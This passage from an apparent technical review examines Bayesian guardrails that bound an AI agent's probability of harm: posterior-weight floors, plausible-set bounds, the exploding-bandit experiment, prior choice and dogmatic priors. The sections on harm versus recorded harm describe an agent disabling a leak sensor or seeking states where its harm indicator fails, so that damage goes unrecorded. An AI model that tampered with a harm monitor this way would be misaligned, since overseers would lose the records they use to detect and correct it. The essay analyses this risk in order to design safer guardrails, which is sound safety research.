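Cohen and colleagues use the lowest probabilities because their learner imitates a person and underestimates how likely the person is to take each action. A guardrail needs the highest probability of harm instead. The proof also covers that case if the observations record harm, because it bounds the sum of the squared errors of all the plausible models.

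The constant is large for reasons that the proof makes clear:

- The weighted average of the top n models has an expected total squared error of at most 6/P(i*) + 3. The full average has the much smaller limit ln(1/P(i*)), but the membership of the top n changes as data arrive, and those changes add error.
- A single model's forecast can be recovered from the average of the models down to its rank and the average of those above it. This means dividing by the model's share of the weight, which may be as small as α, and squaring the result gives a factor of 1/α².
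- At most about 1/α models can be plausible at once, which supplies the third factor of 1/α. Combining the errors of two averages accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

With a prior weight of 0.1 and α = 0.005, the bound is about two billion, compared with 2.3 for the full average. A bound of two billion would allow a hundred billion coin forecasts that are off by 0.1. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could remove it. They also point out that α has to be smaller than P(i*) for their learner, which makes the bound grow roughly as the fourth power of 1/P(i*). The theorem establishes that the total error of the leading models is finite, but the bound is close to useless as an estimate of how long a learner must wait for them to become accurate.

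### Actions the agent has not tried

All these convergence results concern the observed path, the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs. When Cohen and Hutter apply their lemma to an agent, they compare the models' forecasts under the agent's own policy. "The entire future" then means the future if the agent keeps following that policy. If the agent never takes some action, its models' predictions about the effects of that action can differ forever, even as their forecasts under its policy merge.

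Suppose the agent in the unlucky example also has an action it has never taken, with a harm probability of 0.4 under the true model and 0 under the rival. After the unlucky first observation, the posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.4 × 0.0055, or about 0.0022. A guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 1% would allow the action. A million further observations of the fair coin would leave the estimate at 0.0022, even though all the agent's forecasts after the first observation were correct.

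The same is true of false alarms. Cohen and Hutter construct a model that matches the true environment until some chosen event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, the ratio of this model's weight to the true model's stays at its prior value, so the agent cannot tell from past data whether an untested danger is real.

Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the problem that involves recording harm. One model predicts whether harm has occurred, and another predicts whether harm will be recorded. As long as the recording system works, the data cannot distinguish the two models, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that one should not expect the first to prevail, even if the records contain no mistakes. If the system ever fails, the data follow the second model, and the first loses weight relative to it on average.

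Trying an action occasionally helps. Cohen and Hutter show that forecasts for another policy also converge if the agent's own policy gives each action at least a fixed fraction c of the probability that the other policy gives it. The guarantee weakens quickly as the plan gets longer, because an error in forecasts for the next k steps can be up to 1/c^k times as large under the other policy as under the agent's own. With c = 0.1 and k = 3, the error can be up to 1,000 times as large. For a dangerous action, meeting the condition means taking the action with some regularity, which a guardrail is meant to prevent.

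The floor does not have this limitation. It holds under every policy and bounds the weight of the true model as a whole, including that model's predictions about actions nobody has tried. In the unlucky example, the model that correctly gives the action a 40% chance of harm still has a weight of 0.0055, above the floor of 0.005, so a learner that takes account of every model above the floor will include it.

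## From posterior weights to an upper bound on harm

Convergence results describe how the true model's posterior weight behaves. Bengio and colleagues use these results to derive three upper bounds on the probability that an action causes harm under the true model. Below, w is a model's posterior weight and h is the probability the model assigns to the proposed action causing harm; w* and h* are the true model's values.

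### A bound that holds eventually

With independent data, the true model has the largest posterior weight from some time N onward. Bengio and colleagues select a cautious model, the one with the highest product w × h, and use its harm probability as the upper bound. If the cautious model has weight w′ and harm probability h′, then from time N

w* × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h*

The left inequality holds because no model has a higher posterior weight than the true model. The right inequality holds because no model has a higher product of weight and harm than the cautious model. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*.

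The same N works for every action, since it depends only on how the models rank by weight. The calculation needs neither a failure allowance nor the prior weight of the truth. However, the learner cannot tell when N has been reached, and before then the bound can be far too low. In the example with models A, B and C, the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and the harm probabilities are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.4. C has the highest product of weight and harm probability, 0.0040, so the bound is 40%, which is high enough whichever model is true. If C's weight were 0.004 instead, with the difference going to A, C's product would fall to 0.0016, below B's 0.0018, and the bound would drop to 2%. If C were true, the real risk would still be 40%, twenty times the bound.

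For any action that carries some risk, the bound eventually becomes exact. A rival's product is never more than its weight, so once the odds against the truth fall below the true risk h*, the truth has the highest product. This takes longest for the safest actions. If the true risk is one in a thousand, the rivals' combined weight may need to fall to about 0.1% of the total.

If an action's true risk is exactly zero, the bound may never fall to zero. The true model's posterior weight multiplied by its harm probability is zero, so any rival model that keeps some weight and gives harm a positive probability has a higher product. A rival with a posterior weight of one in a trillion and a harm probability of 0.4 could keep the bound at 40% indefinitely.

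### Dividing by the floor

When observations depend on the past, the truth may never take the lead, so there may be no N. The learner can still rely on the floor: with probability at least 1−δ, w* never drops below δ × P(i*). Bengio and colleagues derive what they call the weak harm probability bound from it:

h* ≤ (highest product w × h of any model) ÷ (δ × P(i*))

The bound holds because h* equals w* × h* ÷ w*. Replacing the divisor w* with the floor cannot lower the result, and neither can replacing w* × h* with the highest product. Since the floor holds at all times, a single failure allowance covers the bound for every time and every action.

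Suppose B is true, δ is 5%, and the guarantee starts now, so the current weights serve as the prior. Then P(i*) is 0.09 and the floor is 0.0045.

| Model | Weight × harm probability | Divided by the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.0018 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.0040 | 0.89 |

The weak bound is therefore about 0.89, against a true risk of 0.02. Bengio and colleagues warn that the division can push the bound far above 1, where it is useless because no probability exceeds 1. More data do not fix this. If the posterior converged completely on B, the true model, the highest product would be 0.02 and the bound would rise to 4.4. An action could then pass a 1% threshold only if B gave it a harm probability of at most 0.000045, or about one in 22,000.

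Dividing the posterior predictive by the floor also gives a valid upper bound on h*, because this average is at least as large as any single product. The bound is looser, at 0.0067 ÷ 0.0045, or about 1.5.

### The worst case in the plausible set

The floor is more useful for choosing which models to consult. Bengio and colleagues adapt the plausible set of Cohen and colleagues, whose members each have at least a fraction α of the combined weight of themselves and all models ranked above them. If α is below δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1−δ, at every time and for every action,

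h* ≤ highest h of any model in the plausible set

The combined weight in the definition is at most 1, so the set includes every model with a weight of at least α. The floor keeps the true model's weight above α, so the set includes the true model. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore at least as high as the true model's.

With B true and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.0045. C's weight of 0.01 is well above that, so the set contains all three models and the bound is 0.4. This is less than half the weak bound but still twenty times the true risk. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action under either bound, which is correct because the true risk of 2% also exceeds the threshold.

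The plausible-set bound is lower because it counts each harm probability once. For each model above the floor, the weak bound multiplies the harm probability by the ratio of the model's weight to the floor, which is 2.2 for C and 200 for A.

A plain cutoff at weight α would support the same proof, but it could leave the guardrail with no models. If a thousand models each had a weight of 0.001, none would pass a cutoff of 0.01. The relative rule always admits the top-ranked model. It also keeps the set finite, because the model ranked n-th has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n, so it can belong only if n is at most 1/α. With α at 0.004, no model ranked below 250th qualifies. The limit is tighter when one model has most of the weight, since each further member must enlarge the combined weight by a factor of at least 1/(1−α). If the top-ranked model has 90% of the weight, the set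 has at most 27 members at the same α.

The result also depends on when the guarantee starts. Suppose it starts when the learner still has equal weights of 1/3. The floor is then 0.0167 instead of 0.0045. With α just below that floor, C's current weight of 0.01 is too small for the set, and the bound falls to B's 2%, which is the true risk. But the 5% allowance now has to cover misleading data from the past as well as the future. If C is the true model, this is one of the unlucky runs that the allowance covers, and the true risk is twenty times the bound.

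These figures all use the prior weight of B. A real learner would not know to use that weight, so it has to set α from an estimate of P(i*).

### What more data can lower

The failure allowance δ stays the same however much data arrives, because later data may never undo an unlucky start. A designer can choose a smaller δ in advance, but this requires a smaller α, which admits more models and so may raise the bound and cannot lower it.

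The highest harm probability in the plausible set can fall only if observations bear on the models' disagreement about harm. Suppose A, B and C agree about everything except this action. A million observations of other things would leave their weights at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and the bound at 0.4. Each harmless trial of the action itself, however, would multiply C's weight by 0.6, B's by 0.98 and A's by 0.999 before rescaling. After two such trials, C's weight would be about 0.0036. With α at 0.004, C would leave the set and the bound would drop to 0.02.

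The guardrail prevents these trials because it blocks the action while the bound is 40%. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as another operator's records of the same action. Even after C is ruled out, a guardrail with a 1% threshold would keep blocking the action, which is correct because B is true.

A guardrail that used the posterior predictive would allow the action from the start. If the first trial caused harm, C's weight would rise from 1% to about 60% and the average from 0.67% to about 24%. The guardrail would block the action only after that harm had occurred.

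New data can also bring a model back into the plausible set and raise the bound again. A guardrail can prevent this by permanently discarding a model the first time it drops out. This doesn't increase δ, because with probability at least 1−δ the true model is in the set at every time, and therefore in the intersection of all the sets so far. However, if the true model ever drops out, the guardrail can never readmit it.

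### Harm and recorded harm

Sometimes no observation can test a disagreement about harm. For example, the earlier models of actual harm and recorded harm predict the same observations while the recording system works, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds.

Suppose a chemical plant has a leak sensor, and an agent proposes an action that disables the sensor and releases gas. In one model, which has 0.5% of the posterior weight, harm means an actual leak, so the probability of harm is 1. In the other, which has 99.5%, harm means a leak that the sensor registers, so the probability is 0. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then 0.5%, and a guardrail that used it with a 1% threshold would allow the action. With α at 0.004, the plausible set includes both models, so a guardrail that used the highest harm probability in the set would block the action.

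Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability approaching 1 as α approaches 0, the plausible set contains both models at all times until the recording first fails. Until then, the floor applies to each model separately, because both describe the data correctly. If the model of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, an AI system could therefore avoid the first instance of tampering.

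The protection can disappear quickly after a failure. Suppose the disabled sensor misses a leak, and the model of actual leaks had assigned 99% probability to the sensor registering it. The missing record cuts that model's odds by a factor of about 100, from 1:199 to about 1:20,000, and the model drops out of the set. The floor no longer helps because it applies to whichever model generates the recorded data, which is now the model of registered leaks.

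An agent might deliberately bring about such a failure. Bengio and colleagues describe an environment whose harm indicator is reliable except in a few hard-to-reach states. An agent that reached one of those states could cause harm that the indicator would not record. The plausible set guards against this only if the prior gives enough weight to a model that distinguishes the harm from its record.

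### From one action to a lifetime

The bounds limit the harm probability of one action at a time, and an agent that stays below the threshold on every action can still accumulate a large total risk. The total has a simple limit. Suppose a guardrail with rejection threshold C allows at most T actions. A harmful action must fall under one of two cases:

- The bound was below the true risk when the guardrail allowed the action. The probability that this ever happens is at most δ.
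- The bound was valid, so the action's true harm probability was at most C. Over T actions, the probability of harm in this case is at most T × C.

Adding the two gives

probability of any harm in T allowed actions ≤ δ + T × C

The allowance δ appears only once because the floor covers all times together.

With δ at 5% and C at 1%, the bound is 30% for 25 actions and reaches 100% at 95 actions. Keeping it at 10% over 10,000 actions would require lowering C to one in 200,000. Replacing T × C with 1 − (1−C)^T gives a slightly tighter bound that is also valid, 27% instead of 30% for 25 actions. Bengio and colleagues similarly calculate that, in their own experiment, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would bring the probability of harm to about 93%.

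T × C is looser than necessary when most allowed actions have bounds well below the threshold. A guardrail could instead keep a running total of the bounds for the actions it allows, and stop when the next bound would take the total above a budget. The lifetime limit is then δ plus the budget, however many actions the guardrail allows.

The lifetime limit applies to the joint event that the guardrail allows an action and the action does harm. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that acts only if every causal graph it has retained predicts a benefit, and stresses that the result does not bound harm given that the agent acts.

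The difference can be large. Take the earlier example in which an unlucky first observation, with a 5% chance under the true model, reduces the true model's weight from 0.1 to 0.0055. The true model assigns some untried action a 0.4 probability of harm, and the rival assigns it 0. Suppose α is 0.006, which corresponds to an allowance just over 6%. In 95% of runs the first observation eliminates the rival, and the guardrail blocks the action. In the other 5% the true model falls out of the plausible set, and the guardrail allows the action. The joint probability of acting and causing harm is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, well within the limit. But the guardrail allows the action only in runs where the bound has failed, and in those runs the risk of harm is 40%.

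### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a toy problem named after slot machines in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm to pull and receives a random reward. Bengio notes that a computer can do the Bayesian calculations for this problem exactly. There are ten arms, and each has a random selection from ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of such features it has, and each pull adds normal noise with variance 1.

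The agent gives equal prior weight to each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors. It chooses arms at random but favors those with a higher expected reward under its posterior. An arm whose expected reward is 2 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Each pull changes the posterior and therefore the next choice, so the data are history-dependent.

If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set E to an estimate of the average mean reward of the best arm, about 4. If E is exactly 4, the bandit explodes on 50% of pulls of an arm whose mean reward is 4, 16% if the mean is 3, 2.3% if it is 2, and about 0.1% if it is 1. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intend this to imitate a user whose goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

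The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls with each of four guardrails, for various thresholds C. An episode ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The cheating guardrail has access to the hidden vector and serves as a benchmark.

| Guardrail | What it compares with C | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True harm probability | Near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally above the posterior predictive |
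| Posterior predictive | Weighted average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally below cheating |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Highest in the set | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but falling at C = 0.1 as early deaths become common |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest in the set | Low | Low |
| Independent-data bound | Harm probability of the cautious model | Low, similar to α near 0 | Low, similar to α near 0 |

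For intermediate α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. It was not clearly better than the posterior predictive at any setting that Bengio and colleagues report.

The size of the plausible set explains much of this pattern. When α is above one half, the set contains only the top-ranked vector, because the second-ranked vector can never have more than half the combined weight of the two. The guardrail then acts on that vector alone, and the choice of vector is arbitrary at the first pull, when all the weights are equal.

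When α is at most 1/1,024, the set starts with all 1,024 vectors. For any arm, the worst vector is one in which every feature of the arm counts toward the reward, so the mean reward equals the number of features, which is five on average. An arm can then pass a 10% threshold only if it has at most two features. In about 57% of episodes no arm has so few, so the guardrail rejects all ten and the episode ends before the first pull. With a 1% threshold, this happens in about 90% of episodes. The independent-data bound starts out equally strict, because with equal weights the vector with the highest harm probability also has the highest product. Its use here is only experimental, since the bandit doesn't meet its assumptions of independent data and distinct models.

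An episode is also too short for the set to shrink much. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. A vector that is wrong about one feature gives a mean that is off by 1 for roughly half the arms. Each pull of such an arm lowers the vector's log-odds against the truth by half a nat on average, and they must fall by about 10 nats before the vector leaves the set. That takes around 20 pulls of such arms, or 40 pulls in total, but an episode has at most 25.

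The posterior predictive guardrail looked better in Bengio and colleagues' first version of the experiment, from August 2024. In that version, E was the highest mean reward of any arm in the current episode, and at larger C this guardrail had only slightly more deaths than the cheating one. Its performance may therefore depend heavily on the details of the task. This is relevant to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 work on a disinterested predictor, where the proposed guardrail checks an estimate of the posterior probability of harm instead of a worst case over models. It compares the log-odds of harm from acting with those from abstaining. Their safety argument does not cover harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

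### Proven and observed coverage

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem requires α to be below δ × P(i*), so a given α corresponds to a failure allowance of about α ÷ P(i*). With P(i*) at 1/1,024, the proven coverage is

1 − 1,024 × α

This is about 90% at α = 0.0001 and 49% at α = 0.0005. When α exceeds about 0.001, the value is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

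In 10,000 episodes where the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or deaths, the bound held far more often at larger α than the theorem guarantees. Several things could explain the gap. The floor has to allow for the worst possible pair of models, such as the one in the unlucky example, and the bandit's vectors are much less extreme. A plausible set that no longer contains the true vector can still contain another with a higher harm probability. The theorem also gives a probability that the inequality holds at all times at once, whereas the experiment counted how often it held.

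The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, which matter most, the bound was usually too low when α was large. An agent that seeks reward would do worse than the test suggests, because it favors the dangerous arms, while a uniform policy pulls all arms equally often. The test also gave the learner data from every arm, including those that a working guardrail would have blocked.

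## How the prior sets the strength of the bound

The plausible-set bound requires α to be below δ × P(i*), where P(i*) is the prior weight of the true model. The user cannot find P(i*) without knowing which model is true, so the user has to guess a lower limit for it and set α just below δ times that guess.

The same weight appears in the other guarantees. Here is what they give for P(i*) = 10^-6 and δ = 1%:

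| Guarantee | Dependence on P(i*) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Floor under the true model's weight | δ × P(i*) | 10^-8 |
| Weak harm bound | Divides by δ × P(i*) | Multiplies the highest product by 10^8 |
| Plausible set | At most 1/α members | Up to about 10^8 models |
| Total squared error of the full average | ln(1/P(i*)) | 13.8 |
| Total squared error of the plausible models | (24/P(i*) + 12) ÷ α³ | About 2 × 10^31 |

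Only the bound for the full average grows with the logarithm of 1/P(i*). Cohen and colleagues note that logarithmic growth is typical of Bayesian prediction, whereas error bounds for a learner that relies on its single most probable model tend to grow with 1/P(i*) itself. The bound for a guardrail that uses individual models grows in a way closer to 1/P(i*) than to its logarithm.

The proven bound on the failure probability is α ÷ P(i*), where P(i*) is the prior weight of the true model, so choosing α requires a guess at that weight. A guess that is too low is safe but adds models to the plausible set. If the guess is too high, the guarantee is weaker than the user intended, and they get no warning. For example, a user who wants a 1% bound and guesses a weight of 10^-4 will set α to 10^-6. If the weight is really 10^-6, the bound is 100%. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders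 of magnitude below the true model's weight, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that weight, since it depends entirely on the prior.

The answer is known in the toy example, where a learner imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three clients. The learner has 531,441 possible models of the agent, so with equal weights each would have a prior weight of about 2 × 10^-6. The example sets α at 10^-14, which would then reduce the failure allowance to about five in a billion. After 1,000 steps, the probabilities that the plausible models gave to one recommendation still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44.

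### The cost of a 100-bit truth

An infinite class of models can't have equal weights, so a common choice is a description-length prior, which gives a model with an L-bit description a weight of about 2^-L. If the true model's description is 100 bits long, the length of 12 or 13 characters of text, its weight is about 8 × 10^-31. With δ at 1%, α then has to be below 8 × 10^-33, and the plausible set can have up to about 10^32 members. Before any data arrive, the set includes every model with a description of up to 106 bits. A 1,000-byte program, which is still short for a model of anything complicated, would have a weight of about 10^-2408.

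Under this prior, guessing a lower limit for P(i*) means guessing the maximum length of the true description. The failure allowance doubles for each bit by which the true description is longer than the guess. Seven extra bits, less than one character, raise a 1% allowance above 100%.

Data can remove rivals from this enormous set faster than its size suggests, because the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Suppose the truth has gained nearly all the weight, and consider a rival with a description of 20 bits. The rival started with odds of 2^80 to 1 over the truth and leaves the set when its odds fall below α, so removing it takes about 187 bits of evidence, or 129 nats. If each observation is as informative as a toss of the fair coin against the 0.6 rival, that takes about 6,300 observations. With α at 0.005, which is more than 10^29 times larger, it would take about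 3,000.

The main problem is models whose errors the data never test. A model can match the true one in every respect except that it predicts disaster if the agent takes one particular untried action. If this exception adds k bits to the description, the model has 2^-k times the weight of the true model until the action is tried. Even after the true model reaches a weight of 0.5, the plausible set includes every such model with an exception of up to 105 bits. That is enough to specify one action among 4 × 10^31, so the guardrail would block practically any untried action.

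To avoid causing an event E for the first time, Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on a model of this kind, the one that predicts zero reward forever once E happens. Its prior weight is some fraction c of the weight of the truth, and Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's shortlist covers a share β of the posterior,

probability that the agent causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) ÷ (c × P(i*))

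If the true model takes 100 bits to describe and the event takes 50 more, keeping the bound below 1% requires that the models the agent leaves out hold less than 7 × 10^-48 of the posterior in total. Protecting against a complicated catastrophe means leaving out less of the posterior than protecting against a simple one, and both require the agent to be wary of a vast number of harmless actions too.

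### Starting again from the posterior

Cohen and Hutter say the factor of P(i*) is less of a problem than it looks. A mentor could choose the agent's first N actions, and the posterior after those actions could serve as the prior for the guarantee. The floor also holds for this new prior because Ville's inequality can start from any history.

Suppose N safe observations raise the weight of the true model from 10^-6 to 0.5. With δ at 1%, the limit on α rises from 10^-8 to 0.005, and the maximum size of the plausible set falls from a hundred million models to 200. Most models with untested exceptions also drop out of the set, leaving only those with exceptions of up to six bits.

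The user can see the posterior weights but doesn't know which one belongs to the truth, so the figure of 0.5 for the truth's weight needs justification. For independent data, the square-root bound justifies it. Suppose there are a million models with equal prior weights, and every rival has an affinity of at most 0.995 with the truth, roughly the affinity of the fair coin with the 0.6 rival. After about 3,700 observations, the truth has at least half the posterior weight with probability 99%. The user can then restart with α just below 0.005. The total probability of failure is at most 2%, with 1% allowed for the learning phase and 1% for everything afterwards.

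The length of the learning phase depends on how the other models' predictions differ from the true model's. Cohen and colleagues compare two extremes. If half of the remaining models confidently predict one thing at each step and half predict another, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and learning takes about 20 steps with a million models. If instead only one model differs from the rest at each step, each step rules out a single model. After 1,000 steps the true model's weight has risen from 0.000001 to about 0.000001001, and it needs nearly a million steps to reach 0.5.

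Some rivals agree with the truth throughout all N steps, and these limit what any restart can achieve:

weight of the truth after N steps ≤ P(i*) ÷ (total prior weight of all models, including the truth, that agree with it throughout)

A mentor who never takes a dangerous action provides no evidence about it, so models that differ only over that action belong in this total. Suppose one such model predicts that the action is harmless and started with 999 times the weight of the true model. After a long learning phase, it has a weight of 0.999 and the true model has 0.001. A user who assumes that the true model must have by far the largest weight, and sets α to 0.005, excludes it from the plausible set from the first step. To set α safely, the user would have to judge how the prior divides its weight between these two models, and the N observations don't help with that.

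A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a more active learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it produce varied outputs. This would distinguish between models that predict different results for those outputs. It works for actions that are safe to try, or that the operator can try somewhere safe, but a guardrail is mainly for actions that can't be tested safely.

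### Choosing a language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The usual reply to worries about which machine to choose is that the choice changes the weights by at most a constant factor. One machine can run another's programs with a compiler, so if the compiler is c bits long, switching machines lengthens no description by more than c bits and lowers no weight by more than a factor of 2^c.

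Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, accept that the choice of universal machine is not a serious problem for prediction in the long run. When a learner uses a universal prior to predict a deterministic binary sequence, the number of errors it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the machine therefore changes the bound only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

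Over a finite lifetime, the constant can determine whether the bound is useful. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program has more than m bits, the bound may give no guarantee about the first m predictions. A compiler of 1,000 bits could add on the order of a thousand errors. It could also force the user to divide α by 2^1000, or about 10^301, and α stays that small as data arrive unless the user restarts from a posterior. So the reply is reassuring about total prediction error over a very long run, but it is of little help for a harm bound that someone wants to use this year.

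For agents, the prior's influence can last forever. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on one environment. This environment behaves exactly like the original mixture of models while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the construction's parameter ε is 0.01, this environment has about 99% of the weight.

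The agent never finds out that the threat is empty. While it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so the threatening environment's weight stays at 99%. Deviating is worth at most about 0.0099, since the original mixture has only 1% of the weight and no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it could follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

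This prior differs from the original by only a few bits. For ε = 0.01, the new machine can run the original's programs with a compiler of at most seven bits, so no model's prior weight falls by more than a factor of 128. The change would hardly affect a pure predictor, but the agent may never recover from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

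A dogmatic prior can make a guardrail too strict or too lax. If 99% of the prior goes to a model in which every deviation is disastrous, that model stays in the plausible set and the guardrail blocks every deviation. If 99% goes to a model in which every untried action is harmless, the posterior predictive risk falls to about a hundredth of its former value, so an action whose risk was estimated at 40% now appears to have a 0.4% risk and passes a 1% threshold. The plausible-set bound remains valid in this second case if the user knows to divide α by about 100. The constant-factor reply therefore holds for the validity of the worst-case bound, but not for its usefulness.

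Nobody has found a language that removes the problem. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the stationary distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring a short compiler to and from some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language and do not claim that short programs solve the philosophical problem of priors.

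### When no single model has positive weight

In a continuous class, every individual model usually has a prior weight of zero, so the floor is also zero. Doob's theorem still guarantees convergence for almost every truth under the prior, but Bengio and colleagues call determining which truths those are a delicate problem. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when an observation can take infinitely many values, a prior can give positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth and still lead the learner to certainty about a different distribution.

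A simplified version of his construction shows why. The observations are whole numbers drawn from a geometric distribution in which 1 has probability 1/4 and each later number is three quarters as likely as the one before. Most of the prior goes to a false geometric distribution in which 1 has probability 3/4 and each later number is a quarter as likely as the one before. The rest is spread over truncated copies of the true distribution. Copy m matches the true proportions up to m, gives larger numbers probability zero, and has prior weight proportional to e^(−2^m).

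Copies get arbitrarily close to the truth as m grows, so every neighborhood of the truth has positive prior weight. But each copy is eliminated by the first observation above its limit. After 100 observations, the largest is typically about 17, and the surviving copies have a combined prior weight of about e^(−131,000). The false distribution loses only 2.2 nats per observation, so its likelihood relative to the truth has fallen to about e^(−220). It therefore has far more posterior weight than the surviving copies, and the gap keeps growing.

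If harm means an observation above 20, the true risk is about 0.3% per observation. The learner becomes certain of a model in which the risk is about one in a trillion, and it remains certain even after observations above 20 occur.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that priors statisticians use in practice can also fail. In their example, a learner estimates an unknown quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but have an unknown distribution. The prior for the errors is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, centered on the bell-shaped but heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. This prior allows distributions arbitrarily close to any symmetric one, but it puts all its weight on discrete distributions. As a result, the learner compares possible values of the quantity almost as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution.

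For some true error distributions, the posterior never converges to the true value. Suppose that value is 0 and the errors cluster tightly around −2 and +2. The Cauchy likelihood then has two peaks, near −1.73 and +1.73, and a dip at 0. Random variation in the data determines which peak is higher, so the posterior keeps swinging between two wrong values.

Schwartz's 1965 theorem excludes such failures because it measures closeness by relative entropy. For every ε above zero, the prior must give positive weight to the models within ε nats of the truth. In the geometric example, the truncated copies have infinite relative entropy because they rule out possible observations, and the false distribution is 2.2 nats away, so the prior gives no weight to models within 2 nats of the truth.

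The proof compares two rates. Models within ε of the truth lose at most about ε nats per observation, so after t observations their total contribution is at least roughly their prior weight times e^(−εt). Schwartz's other condition, that data can test the truth against distant models, makes the distant models' contribution shrink like e^(−ct) for some positive c. Because the first condition holds for every ε, one can choose ε smaller than c, so the nearby models' contribution eventually dominates.

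The weight of a neighborhood can also replace P(i*) in the limit on prediction error. For independent data,

expected total relative entropy over t observations ≤ ln(1 ÷ weight of the neighborhood) + ε × t

For a fair coin and a uniform prior over its bias, the biases within 0.01 of one half have a total prior weight of 0.02, and each is at most 0.0002 nats per toss from the truth. Over 10,000 tosses, the limit is therefore −ln 0.02 + 10,000 × 0.0002, or about 3.9 + 2 = 5.9 nats. This is a useful guarantee for the average forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is in the plausible set. A guardrail over a continuous class therefore needs either a finite grid of models or a different proof.

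### Environments that contain other learners

Giving the truth positive weight is harder when the environment includes agents that are also learning. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs but not their opponents' strategies. In their terms, a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. If both players' beliefs contain one, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

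The difficulty is finding a class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who learn over that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set time or until another player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, some strategy in the class is a best response. The example works only because the game is known and the class is tiny.

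Broad classes of environments run into circularity, because one player's best strategy depends on predicting an opponent who is predicting that player. AIXI learns over all computable environments but is not itself computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI may fall outside the class. Several economists proved impossibility results for the general problem.

The first formal solution, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. A program could ask the oracle which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then print the other one, so any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers at random, with equal probabilities, which makes both symbols equally likely and removes the contradiction. The resulting class contains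 all computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian learners over the class. Wyeth and colleagues describe the 2016 paper as the conference version of their own. They write that the 2016 version did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem for known games, and they supply the missing proof.

The condition has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, absolute continuity, is enough for forecasts to merge. The floor requires the stronger form, in which the true environment has positive prior weight. Even then, the construction alone doesn't give a user a number. It is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it ever more closely but can't determine how close the approximation is.

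### Whether the prior washes out

Philosophers call the fading influence of the prior "washing out". Many Bayesians have cited theorems on the merging of opinions to defend subjective priors. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), objects that the theorems give little information about how long washing out takes and apply only to people who already agree on which events have probability zero. He also calls the results "narcissistic", because the learner's own prior assigns probability 1 to convergence.

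Gordon Belot takes the objection further in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He considers hypotheses about an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that no finite amount of data can settle, such as the hypothesis that the sequence contains only zeros from some point on. A learner is open-minded about such a hypothesis if, whatever data it has seen, some further data would make it think the hypothesis more likely than not, and other further data would make it think the hypothesis less likely than not. Alternating the two kinds of data produces a sequence on which the learner changes its mind forever. Belot shows that these sequences are typical in a topological sense, since the exceptions form a meager set. Yet the learner has to be certain that it will converge to the truth. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance, or "orgulity", an old word for pride.

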